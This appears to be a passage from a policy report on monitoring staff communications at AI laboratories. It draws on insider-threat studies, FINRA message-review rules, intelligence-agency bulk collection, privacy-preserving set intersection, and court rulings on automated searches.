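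Senator and colleagues also measured how useful the top of the list would be to an analyst. Among the 50 most suspicious "user-days" (one person's activity on one day), malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data as a whole. The value of this depends on how rare malicious days are. If one in 10,000 user-days were malicious, the top 50 would include a malicious one only about a third of the time, but if one in 1,000 were, the top 50 would include about three, and reviewing them would be well worth an analyst's time.

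These results are more persuasive than those from invented companies because the innocent activity was real, including late nights, changed projects and forgotten passwords. But the insiders were invented, so the experiment can't establish how many actual spies the system would catch. A real spy might be more careful, or might do something that nobody had thought to invent. The experiment also assumed that the employees were innocent. If one of them really was stealing files, flagging that person would have counted as a false alarm for PRODIGAL.

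### How insiders write

PRODIGAL looked mainly for unusual activity. In *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change* (2013), Taylor, Dando and colleagues asked whether insiders can be identified from their emails. In a six-hour simulation of office work, 54 participants searched databases and exchanged information about an organised crime case. After the first of four stages, the researchers secretly offered a quarter of them an incentive to pass information to an outsider.

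In their emails, these participants began to refer to themselves more than their colleagues did, express more negative emotion and use more words associated with mental effort. People in conversation usually adopt some of each other's habits of speech, but the insiders' language grew less like that of their teammates as the day went on.

This is evidence that betraying colleagues can affect how someone writes. It is weaker evidence that monitoring can give early warning, because the participants became insiders when the researchers recruited them, not because they were already unhappy. The change in tone followed the decision to leak and may have come from the strain of keeping a secret. If so, a trigger based on tone would detect leaking only after it had begun.

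Taylor and colleagues compared insiders with co-workers doing the same task on the same day. They did not compare them with people who had innocent reasons to be upset, which is the comparison an employer most needs. A researcher going through a divorce may also write more about herself, sound more negative and drift away from her team. Only 13 or 14 participants were insiders, and they had six hours to show a change, while a real spy might have years to get used to the role.

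### What invented companies can't show

Language models are much better than 2013 software at understanding sarcasm, anger and context, but the 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier, including those by Flynt and by Alghamdi and colleagues, used synthetic data. Such tests are useful for comparing models and finding their mistakes because the right answers are known.

Simulations can't show whether an unhappy employee is dangerous, because the person who writes the simulation decides that in advance. Flynt made the disgruntled Tasha a risk, so a model that detected her change of tone got credit for finding a threat. In a real company, the same model might flag a hundred people who write like Tasha and never misuse a file. The simulated false-alarm rate also depends on how many innocent people the author chose to make angry, tired or odd.

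Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reached a similar judgement about nuclear sites in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They explain that there are so few known cases that developers have to rely on substitute measures of performance, which may not carry over to real use. They cite a machine-learning system that detected anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy, but caution that even systems with high scores can fail when they are looking for something as rare as an insider threat. For software that scores how trustworthy people are, they call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle.

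They advise having a person investigate every alert before anyone acts on it. They also warn that people tend to trust automated systems even when the output is wrong, so human review will catch fewer errors if the reviewer sees only a risk score. An alert should instead list the specific behaviour that triggered it and separate what the monitored person did from what the software inferred.

### The case for watching mood

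*Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), is more favourable to reading staff messages for signs of trouble. INSA is an American membership organisation, and its insider-threat subcommittee wrote the advice for defence contractors. The paper suggests that AI can examine internal communications for early signs of disengagement or intent to cause harm. The software would look for changes in tone, along with drops in productivity and unusual access to files.

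An employer could then respond before anyone had done anything wrong. INSA suggests having the personnel department approach angry employees and giving security training to those whom an outsider may be manipulating. An act trigger usually comes too late for this, because once someone has copied 4,000 files to a removable drive, the employer is dealing with a theft. It can also miss a leaked idea, which may involve no suspicious act.

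The Security Level 5 draft reproduces a passage on insider threats from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency whose security rules the draft builds on. The institute reports compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. It suggests using such signs to decide whom to monitor more closely, but warns that drawing on personnel records for this could raise significant privacy concerns.

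INSA cautions that AI can misread behaviour and that intrusive monitoring can damage trust. It wants employers to notice every pattern of disengagement and evaluate it "through a risk lens", though without treating every disengaged employee as a threat. In practice, this would mean scanning everyone's messages for mood and assessing anyone who seemed unhappy.

### Most disaffected people are harmless

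The evidence that insider threats were often disgruntled comes from people who were caught, so it doesn't show how many disgruntled employees become threats. INSA gives the example of a Defense Intelligence Agency employee accused in 2025 of trying to share secrets out of anger at President Trump. Many other federal employees were presumably angry at him that year and leaked nothing. Past cases may also overstate the link, since an employer who watches unhappy staff more closely will catch more of them.

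Suppose that 500 of the hypothetical laboratory's 3,000 employees are disaffected, including all three violators. This assumption favours the program, because some spies act for money and others, like Flynt's Jax, hide their feelings. Even if the program recognised disaffection perfectly, it would flag 497 innocent people along with the three violators. Better language models can't solve this problem, because the program in this example already judges everyone's mood correctly.

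Some of the 497 would be people the laboratory badly needs to hear from. The OpenAI employees who spent years warning their managers about weak security had reason to sound frustrated, and so did the FDA scientists who thought their agency was approving unsafe devices. A tone score doesn't show whether a complaint is justified. Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring systems may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious, and that employers could use the systems for harassment or retribution.

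An alert about what a researcher did is also fairer to her than one about her mood. If the software reports that she copied 4,000 files on Sunday night, she can explain that she was moving an experiment to a new server, and an investigator can check. If it reports that her messages have become 30% more negative, she can hardly prove that she isn't resentful, and an angry denial might raise her score. The European Union bans some forms of emotion recognition at work.

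An employee's mood may still be useful evidence after an act has aroused suspicion. In the earlier example, a test flagged 30 innocent people and about three guilty ones, so 8% of the suspects were guilty. If all violators were disaffected and only a sixth of other employees were, learning that a suspect was disaffected would raise the chance of guilt to about 35%. If only half of violators were disaffected, it would rise to about 21%. Neither figure would justify dismissing anyone, but either could help an investigator decide whom to talk to first.

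The order of the two steps greatly affects privacy. A laboratory that starts with mood has to scan the messages of all 3,000 employees, while one that starts with acts has to consider the mood of about 33 and could ask a manager instead of searching their chat. However, starting with acts gives up the early warning that INSA wants, and it will miss insiders who never do anything that sets off a trigger.

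Colleagues can supply some of that warning. NITTF notes that after an arrest for espionage, co-workers have sometimes admitted noticing suspicious conduct. They had said nothing because they thought it unimportant, didn't know how to report it or didn't want to be a "snitch". Training and a trusted way to report concerns would address those reasons. But some colleagues would report a person merely for being difficult, so an investigator should still ask what the person has done.

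## Banks' scanning of traders' messages

Financial firms have scanned staff email for suspicious words since at least the mid-2000s, under published rules that an AI laboratory could copy. Unlike spies, brokers who promise clients a certain profit are common enough that regulators make firms look for them. About 3,300 American broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or on their own account) must preserve their business records, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025), a summary of a government notice.

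American regulators once required firms to review all of a broker's correspondence about securities trades. Email made that difficult, and in 1998 the regulators let each firm decide how much to read. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, recounts this history in *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). So firms stopped reading everything because there was too much of it, not to protect employees' privacy. They still have to store messages about the business, whether or not anyone reads them.

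### What regulators require

The main American rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires firms to have procedures for reviewing their correspondence with outsiders and their internal messages about the securities business. Some subjects always need review, including customer complaints and instructions about clients' money. The firm decides how much of everything else to review, according to the risk. A registered principal, or licensed supervisor, must do the review or delegate it.

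These requirements have been stable. The amendment in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-02 Attachment A* (2024) added a programme of remote office inspections but did not change the text on messages. No title in FINRA's *Notices* for 2026, up to 1 December, mentions a change to the review of internal messages.

EU law ties firms' monitoring and recording duties to trading. The Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange or execute transactions to have systems for detecting and reporting suspicious orders and trades. The MiFID II directive requires firms to record calls and electronic messages about client orders and their own dealing, and to keep the records for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. Firms must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from doing this business on private equipment that the firm cannot record.

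American firms also have to check trades, under a FINRA rule that covers employees' accounts and accounts the firm carries for their spouses and for children who live with or depend on them. A suspicious trade is a behaviour trigger, and the firm can then read the trader's messages to find out what he knew when he placed the order.

### One email's path through the system

Suppose a client asks whether a bond fund could lose money, and the broker replies, "Nobody can guarantee it won't, but I'd be surprised."

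The firm first stores the email. Broker-dealers must keep communications for three years and investment advisers for five, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. The record must show who wrote the message and who reviewed it, and the firm must produce it if FINRA asks. FINRA, an outside body, therefore already has a right to see the business messages of staff at thousands of companies, which is part of what inspectors would need under an international AI agreement.

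Next, software compares the email with the firm's lexicon, which probably includes the word "guarantee" because brokers must not promise returns. FINRA's guidance uses this word to illustrate false alarms. Many firms end every email with a disclaimer stating that they do not guarantee something, so flagging every use of the word would flag all their mail. FINRA suggests that the software should be able to ignore such footers. It would still flag this broker's email, because he used the word in his own sentence to warn the client.

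The email then goes into a queue of alerts. FINRA allows a firm to leave some lexicon hits unreviewed if it records its reasons.

If someone reviews the message, the reviewer may be an unlicensed assistant, but the supervisor remains responsible for the result. Brokers can't normally review their own messages. The reviewer has to record the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. FINRA warns that just opening an email doesn't count as reviewing it. In this example, the reviewer would see that the broker had refused to promise anything and would close the alert.

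If he had written "I guarantee it won't", the reviewer would have passed the email to a supervisor or the compliance department. The firm might then move from trigger-based to targeted monitoring and read much more of his correspondence. FINRA recommends concentrated reviews of an employee's email after a customer complaint, an audit finding or a regulator's inquiry, and suggests that people with a disciplinary record may warrant heavier sampling.

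### Random samples

A lexicon that flags the word "guarantee" would miss a broker who makes the same improper promise by writing "You can't lose on this one". FINRA noted in 2007 that lexicons also could not detect words in encrypted files and could miss text inside images. It therefore advises firms to consider combining a lexicon with a random sample of messages, though it sets no minimum percentage for the sample.

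Take an invented brokerage whose 2,000 staff send 100,000 messages a day, ten of them improper. The lexicon flags 1,000 messages, including six of the ten, so its precision is 0.6%. Reviewers also read a random 0.5% of the 99,000 unflagged messages, or 495 a day. The number of missed violations they should expect to find is the number missed, *m*, times the share sampled, *s*:

expected finds per day = *ms* = 4 × 0.005 = 0.02

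They would find one about every 50 working days. Random sampling is therefore a very poor way to catch brokers, but it helps the firm estimate how much its lexicon misses. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen messages and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below roughly 3/*n*. To be 95% confident that the lexicon was missing fewer than ten improper messages a day, they would have to read about 29,700 messages, or 60 days of samples, without finding a violation.

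Reviewers would read a randomly chosen message from the average employee about every four working days, even though it had set off no alert. Removing names, as suggested earlier for treaty inspectors, would be harder here because reviewers often need to know who is writing to whom.

### Why firms notice false alarms more than missed cases

The 0.6% in this example is invented, and real figures are hard to find. FINRA tells firms to evaluate their lexicons periodically, but neither the rule nor the guidance requires them to publish the results or meet a target for false alarms. Companies that sell surveillance software quote figures, but they have an interest in making the older products look bad.

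A FINRA fine against the brokerage Raymond James over its email supervision suggests how a lexicon can deteriorate. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* reports that the firm did not regularly test its lexicon, though Behavox sells surveillance software and is not a neutral source. The firm added and removed keywords only to reduce false positives, not to cover new kinds of misconduct. In a separate review by branch managers, brokers chose which of their own emails the managers would see.

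Banks have an incentive to flag fewer messages because reviewers complain about the time they waste on false alarms, while missed violations go unnoticed until a client or regulator finds them. A laboratory under pressure from annoyed researchers would be tempted to tune its triggers the same way. That would be good for privacy, but management might go on believing that the system worked.

### Replacing the lexicon with a language model

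A language model can use the rest of the conversation to interpret a message. Given the client's question and the broker's reply, it could recognise "Nobody can guarantee it won't" as a warning and "You can't lose on this one" as a promise. It can also read images, which closes one of the gaps that FINRA described in 2007. It would still have difficulty interpreting "Same as we discussed at lunch", because the archive doesn't contain the facts that make the message innocent or criminal.

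It is uncertain how much better language models do on real traders' messages, because the tests described earlier, such as Flynt's, used invented companies. Banks have good reason not to release chats that discuss their clients' business.

Language models also make accountability harder. FINRA's 2014 guidance made each supervisor responsible for any deficiency in a screening system's criteria that left the system poorly designed, according to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). A supervisor can read a lexicon, see which word caused an alert and notice that a word is missing, but she can't be sure from reading a language model's instructions which messages it will flag. The model can produce a reason for each decision, but that reason may not be what determined the result. FINRA's older guidance requires firms to understand the limitations of their automated tools.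 For a language model, this probably means testing it on old messages with known answers, and again whenever the model or its instructions change.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, has a new topic area on generative AI. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI*, advises firms to test generative AI tools regularly and to monitor their inputs and outputs. That advice concerns AI tools in general, which would include a model that screens messages.

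Language models also make it much easier to expand the purpose of monitoring. To search for a new kind of misconduct with a lexicon, a firm has to compile a new list of words and deal with the false alarms, while with a language model it only has to add a sentence to the instructions. The firm could just as easily add an instruction to find messages about pay or joining a union.

### WhatsApp and $2.3 billion in fines

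A firm can scan only the messages it has. From December 2021, American regulators fined dozens of financial firms because their staff had discussed business on WhatsApp, iMessage and similar apps, and the firms had kept no copies. The industry calls these messages "off-channel".

The two regulators were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. JPMorgan paid the first large penalty, $200 million. Finance Magnates reported that 16 firms paid a total of $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS. In August 2024 the SEC settled with another 26 firms. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) reported that senior employees were among those who had routinely used unapproved channels.

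The SEC alone counts 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, or about $24 million per action. Under its current leadership, the commission has called these cases a misallocation of resources that "identified no direct investor harm" (*SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the size of the fines, but it is weaker evidence that the messages were harmless, since investigators can't easily find wrongdoing in conversations that nobody kept.

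FINRA is still penalizing firms for doing business on unapproved messaging platforms. *FINRA Is Still Following Off-Channel Enforcement Even If the SEC Isn’t Leading* (Hoyle, 2026) reports that the chief executive and senior staff of Velox Clearing routinely did client business on WeChat, and that the firm failed to keep more than 10,000 messages. Its compliance staff had raised the problem, but nobody acted. In June 2025 Velox received $1.3 million in sanctions from FINRA and another $500,000 from the SEC. Hoyle works for a company that sells message archives and so benefits if firms stay worried, but other reports agree with him about FINRA. *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealer $600K For Off-Channel Violations* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that FINRA fined a San Francisco firm in March 2026 over unapproved messaging platforms. In August, *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026) found that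 FINRA's examiners were still looking for business on such platforms.

The rules on which messages firms must keep may become narrower. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants them to cover only messages to clients that are substantively about investment advice or transactions. In *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices*, SIFMA also asks the SEC to drop its test of whether a message concerns the firm's "business as such", which SIFMA considers vague. The SEC put a proposal to clarify or remove that test on its agenda for October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). If the SEC adopted SIFMA's version, firms could discard most internal chat.

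### From the office system to the personal phone

The fines show that a great deal of business took place outside the monitored channels, but not that monitoring was the reason. Many brokers probably used WhatsApp because their clients did, and SIFMA argues that better rules would help firms meet clients' expectations. In a clearer case of concealment, FINRA fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker in October 2025. He had sent off-channel messages and, Hoyle reports, deleted the evidence.

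Whatever the motive, the gap creates pressure to monitor personal phones. That pressure predates WhatsApp. In 2007 FINRA expected firms to ban business messages to the public from employees' own devices unless the firm could supervise and keep the messages. It also suggested that firms consider getting agreements that let them access those devices, and banning the devices from sensitive areas of the office. Some firms already made staff certify every year that they were not using outside email for work.

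Leniency toward firms that report themselves adds to the pressure on firms to look for violations. When the SEC fined twelve firms a total of more than $63 million, it substantially reduced the penalty for one that had reported itself, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*. But a firm can only report violations it knows about, and the evidence is on its employees' phones, alongside their messages to family and friends.

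AI tools are another unmonitored channel, since an employee can paste a client's details into a chatbot on a personal account. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests giving staff approved AI tools to reduce such use. This is better than searching phones, because most people will use a convenient official channel if they have one. But it does little to stop people who are hiding something, and researchers who wanted to pass on a secret would have much more reason than a busy broker to avoid the company's chat.

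### How far the comparison holds for research

A bank's compliance staff know fairly well what they are looking for. Insider dealing means trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and courts have decided many cases, though lawyers argue about borderline ones. A forbidden idea has no such definition, for the reasons given earlier about the draft treaty.

Banks also have examples they can use to train or test a classifier. FINRA makes reviewers record what they did about significant problems, so each firm accumulates years of messages that a person has judged. The old lexicon flagged most of these messages, so a classifier trained on them will tend to miss what the lexicon missed. Random samples correct for this, but slowly. A laboratory would start with almost no examples. It might have a few past leaks, but it would have no past violations for research that no agreement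 yet forbids.

If a message looks suspicious, a bank can also check whether the writer bought the shares, and most innocent remarks lead to no trade. For forbidden research, the nearest equivalent is the log of experiments, which would show whether anyone tried the idea. A leaked idea may leave no such record, because the recipient can use it inside another company.

The comparison works best for secrets a laboratory can list in advance, such as the code name of an unreleased model or the exact settings of a training run. A trigger could flag messages to outsiders that contain them, much as a bank scans for the name of a company its advisers are helping to sell. But like the FDA's K-numbers, these details would also appear in ordinary work.

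Banks use another method that AI laboratories could borrow more easily. Under rules that FINRA cited in 2007, a bank's investment analysts had to copy in the legal and compliance department when they wrote to other departments about the content of a research report. The trigger was the combination of sender, recipient and topic, and the senders applied it themselves. A laboratory could do the same for a few sensitive exchanges, such as those between the people who train its most advanced model and an outside company. Everyone in the conversation would know who was reading it, and nobody would have to scan the rest of their mail. This method would not catch a researcher who deliberately left compliance off an email.

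## Bulk interception by intelligence agencies and narrower alternatives

Unlike American brokers, who store their messages because regulators require it, intelligence agencies store the communications of people they don't suspect because they can't tell which of them will matter later. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about such programmes at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the White House then asked whether better software would let the agencies collect less.

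### Can software replace bulk collection?

In a January 2014 directive, President Obama asked whether new software could make it easier to collect information about chosen targets instead of collecting in bulk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the question to the National Research Council, whose committee took briefings from the agencies and studied unclassified examples of how analysts use stored records. An analyst might trace a known suspect's contacts and then their contacts, look for the new number of a suspect who keeps changing phones, or sort a list of numbers by how urgent a threat their owners posed.

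The agencies told the committee that these examples were incomplete. All of them involved identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, and the council thought that examples involving message content might have suggested other alternatives.

Every example relied partly on records of past events. The council concluded that "no software technique" could fully substitute for bulk collection when analysts learn of a new target and have to answer questions about the past. Language models have improved enormously since 2015, but they still can't search messages that were never stored.

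The council left open whether the privacy gained by collecting less would be worth the information lost, and it did not conclude that bulk collection should continue. Two official review groups had already judged the bulk collection of Americans' phone records unjustified, and the council saw no conflict between their judgement and its own technical finding.

### What this means for researchers' messages

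A trigger works well for secrets a laboratory can list in advance, such as a code name, and the software doesn't have to store anything it doesn't flag. To find out who discussed a training method before it appeared in the press, a laboratory needs an archive, and OpenAI's reported searches also need one.

The council described some partial substitutes for an archive. If similar events are likely to recur soon, an agency can start collecting after the first one. A laboratory could do the same to investigate someone who leaks every month, but this wouldn't help if the person leaks only once. Other records can also partly replace an archive. For example, a log of who opened a file may be enough to start an investigation, even if the laboratory deletes its chat messages.

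Deleting messages sooner is another compromise. If the invented laboratory's staff sent 300,000 messages a day, a 30-day archive would hold 9 million, while a three-year archive like a broker-dealer's would hold about 330 million. The shorter archive would still contain the message about the data mix that a news site reported three weeks later. But it would have lost the questions about meeting rooms that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal agent roughly six weeks before anyone found the recorder.

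### Automatic controls on an archive

Where agencies keep bulk data, the council recommended developing software to control how analysts use it. Analysts could reach the data only by sending a query to a program called a guard. The guard would check the query against the rules, release only permitted results, and record the query and those results in a log that nobody could alter. Auditors would then review the log with the help of software.

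At the invented laboratory, a security officer could ask the guard for every message containing a certain code name that left the company last month. If she asked for everything one researcher had written since May, the guard would refuse unless a lawyer had approved the request. The NSA had a similar rule for its domestic phone records, which analysts could query only with a reasonable suspicion that the target belonged to a foreign terrorist organisation.

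These controls also make outside checks easier, because an inspector can examine the guard's software and rules without seeing the data. Staff representatives could do this at a laboratory. Somebody would still have to confirm that the company was running the software the representatives had examined, and people would have to decide the cases too complicated for the software.

It is hard to write the rules in a form that software can apply. The council found conflicting definitions in the existing rules for intelligence agencies. A laboratory would have similar trouble with a rule such as "exclude protected whistleblowing", for the reasons seen at the FDA. A guard could more easily enforce a limit on how much anyone may export. Such a limit might have stopped the FDA from sending out 80,000 pages of surveillance records for printing, although the agency would still have held them.

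The council also suggested arranging filters in a sequence, starting with tests that need little computation and using more demanding ones only for what remains. A laboratory could check the recipient of each message first and have a language model read only those sent to outsiders. If these made up 5% of its messages, the model would read 15,000 a day instead of 300,000. This protects most internal conversation and would still catch an email to a journalist, but it would miss a leak that passed through a colleague first.

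### Matching encrypted lists

Cryptography can go further than a guard by letting investigators search records they cannot read. The standard example comes from an FBI investigation of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three at the right times, and it belonged to one of the robbers, but the FBI had also obtained the numbers of about 150,000 innocent people.

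*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) uses a technique called privacy-preserving set intersection to find a single phone without revealing the others. Several agencies take part, and each holds a key that the others don't have. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) explains the steps and gives a faster version.

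The phone numbers start out encrypted under every agency's key, by a method that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same number, so nobody can see which numbers appear twice. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a new layer of a different kind, which always turns the same number into the same code. When all the agencies have finished, they can compare the codes and decrypt only those that appear in every list.

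The new layers work because the order in which the agencies add them does not affect the result. To encrypt a number *m*, an agency raises it to a secret power *k* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number *p*:

code = *m*ᵏ mod *p*

Two agencies could encode the number 2 using the prime 23 and secret powers of 3 and 5. Each agency raises the number it receives to its secret power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. If the first agency goes first, it turns 2 into 8 (from 2³), and the second turns 8 into 16 (from 8⁵). If the second agency goes first, it turns 2 into 9 (from 2⁵), and the first turns 9 into 16 (from 9³). Both orders give 16, so the agencies can match two copies of the number without seeing it. In practice they would use primes hundreds of digits long, since anyone could break a code this small.

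The original version took almost two hours to process 150,000 records, and the improved one took 10.5 minutes. If the agencies find far more matches than they expected, any one of them can stop the others from revealing the names by deleting its key. The agencies can also record how often investigators use the method.

A laboratory could use it after the three leaks in the earlier example, which left the source and about three innocent people on all three access lists. If access were assigned at random, about 810 people would be on at least one list. If the security team, the lawyers and a representative elected by staff each held a key, investigators would see roughly four names instead of 810. The benefit would be small if the security team could read the original lists, so someone else would have to keep them.

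Segal and colleagues extended the method to tracing a suspect's contacts, where searches grow quickly. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three steps out reaches about 27,000 people (30³). One call to a popular pizza restaurant can link the suspect to all its other customers. Their system keeps the identities of everyone the search reaches encrypted unless they also appear on another list. The FDA's contractors had no such restriction when they drew up a list of "actors" from the scientists' correspondents.

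### Revealing only the answer to an agreed question

Set intersection answers only one kind of question. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general aim. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, agreed in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, since it can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

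Suppose a treaty inspector and a laboratory agree on the question, "Did anyone start a training run larger than the limit?" The inspector needs an answer but has no need for the company's job logs. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts:

- Input privacy means that the inspector's program can process the logs without showing them to the inspector.
- Output privacy means that the inspector can't work backwards from the answer to other facts about the logs.
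- Input verification gives the inspector evidence that the logs are genuine.
- Output verification gives evidence that the agreed program produced the answer.
- Flow governance prevents either side from changing the question alone.

Output privacy is easy to underestimate. An inspector who asks whether anyone in a team of 20 discussed a topic, and then asks about the same team without one member, may learn that this person discussed it. An agreement would have to limit which questions an inspector can combine, as well as each individual question.

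Input verification also has a gap. A digital signature can prove that a log came from the company's server, but not that the log is complete. If researchers have moved their conversation to personal phones, the system's answer will be correct for the logged messages but won't cover the ones on those phones.

### What works on ordinary writing

Set intersection works today on exact items, such as account names, phone numbers and the digital fingerprints of files. It could show that a file found outside the company is identical to one on an employee's laptop. It can also match an exact phrase, but ordinary set intersection would miss a copy with one word changed.

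A newer kind of set intersection tolerates small differences between items. *Fuzzy PSI via Oblivious Protocol Routing*, by Richardson, Rosulek and Xu, describes a method that reveals pairs of items that are close enough to each other. In principle, a laboratory could apply this to the embeddings described earlier to find messages similar to a leaked sentence without revealing the rest. But comparing long embeddings for every message in an archive would take far more computation than comparing phone numbers.

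Judging whether a message gives away a secret requires a language model. Some cryptographic methods can, in theory, run any program on encrypted data, but Trask and colleagues warned that one of the main ones needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. A large language model performs billions of calculations for each word, so this method is unsuitable, for now, for scanning all of a laboratory's chat.

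A more practical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can decrypt the messages, run the model on them and release only its verdict. The people operating the computer should not be able to read the messages, but everyone has to trust the chip. That may be acceptable inside one company, but an inspector's government might be able to extract the keys, as sceptics of treaty verification have warned. These methods can keep unflagged messages private, but they don't make the model more accurate, and every false alarm still reveals an innocent message.

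### Does it matter if only a machine reads your messages?

These methods are most valuable if the harm of surveillance comes from people seeing the messages. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended that view in a 2005 newspaper article quoted by TeachPrivacy. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and its initial sorting keeps intelligence officers from seeing most of the data.

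The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about drug-sniffing dogs in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). Police had stopped a driver for speeding, and while one officer wrote a warning ticket, another walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted to the boot, where police found marijuana. The justices ruled six to two that the sniff did not violate the Constitution, because a well-trained dog reveals only whether drugs are present and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing illegal drugs.

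The court distinguished this from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police pointed a heat detector at a house to find lamps used for growing marijuana. Using the detector was a search because it could also detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

These rulings concern the police, but the distinction is useful for judging workplace triggers. A program that checks whether an email to an outsider contains an exact copy of a secret file is like the dog. A program that scores everyone's mood is much more like the heat detector, because it reports feelings people are entitled to have. The comparison between file matching and the dog is still imperfect, since researchers may lawfully possess the company's secrets and sometimes have permission to send them to a partner.

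Dogs also make mistakes. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited one dog that gave false alerts between 7% and 38% of the time, and tests in which the rate ranged from 12.5% to 60%. After a false alert, police open the boot and see whatever the driver keeps there, just as a reviewer who opens an innocent email sees whatever it contains.

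Bambauer (2024), in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, is more favourable to automated searches. She argues that a search can protect privacy better than ordinary police work if it reveals a person's data only after a highly probable match and withholds everything irrelevant. In her view, the main danger is the power officials gain from detecting nearly every offence, because American criminal law is so broad that almost anyone could face punishment and officials could choose whom to pursue. She would accept such searches if the authorities used them evenhandedly and the law reserved imprisonment for serious wrongs.

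The argument applies well to employers. Most researchers have probably broken some company rule, perhaps by sending a document to a personal account to print it. A perfectly accurate scanner would find every violation, and a manager could still overlook those of favoured employees and dismiss a critic for the same thing.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a search that narrowed its results in stages. Police had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones near a robbed credit union. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Google provided more detail about fewer people at each stage and finally gave police three names. The court ruled that obtaining about two hours of one suspect's location data was a search, but left open whether the search was reasonable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson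 would have ruled it unconstitutional, partly because no judge supervised the narrowing. Her objection suggests that laboratories could have someone independent approve each step from a flag to a name to a full set of messages.

### The case against machine reading

Security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that surveillance by algorithm leaves privacy intact. In *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, he points out that the Defense Department has defined "collect" to mean that a person looks at or analyses the data. By that definition, an agency could store everyone's email and truthfully deny collecting it. The National Research Council instead defined data as collected once it is stored. A laboratory that promises not to "collect" private messages should therefore say which meaning it intends.

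Machines may also be worse for privacy than human readers in some ways. In *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, Bankston and Stepanovich describe privacy advocates' argument that software can read far more, far faster than people and has a perfect memory. The ACLU adds that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it affects the quality of what gets flagged or retained. Posner was writing about computers that searched for names and phone numbers, but a current language model could infer from a few messages that a researcher is pregnant or looking for another job, and include that in a summary for her manager.

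Scanning software can harm a researcher even if nobody reads her messages. If a high risk score automatically suspends her access to the computing cluster, she may lose a week's work before anyone reviews the case. Knowing about the scanner may also make her more cautious about what she writes, an effect researchers have tried to measure among monitored employees.

A possible compromise is to judge automated steps by whether a person could observe the data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review note on American foreign intelligence surveillance, proposes this test. Under it, software that checks a message and immediately discards it does little harm, while an archive is more serious even if nobody has opened it. The test fits the FDA case better than Posner's view does, because a contractor put the whole collection online, including pages that no investigator had needed.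 But it is not enough on its own, because it doesn't cover automatic penalties or the effect on people who know about the scanner.

### How a trigger list can grow unseen

Even people who accept machine scanning for one purpose may worry about what the software will look for next. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on customers' devices for known images of child sexual abuse before the photos went to iCloud. Software on the device would compare a short fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints of illegal images. Apple would learn of matches only after about 30 had accumulated, and a person would then review low-resolution copies of the matching photos.

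In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other computer security specialists argued that such systems could not be made safe, though they acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best people in the field. Their main concern was that customers could not see what was on the list. Apple could not publish the images because they were illegal to possess, and a fingerprint does not reveal what picture it came from. If a government added a photo of a banned religious leader, the software would search for it in the same way.

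China had already done something similar in 2009, when it required a program called Green Dam on every new PC sold in the country. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

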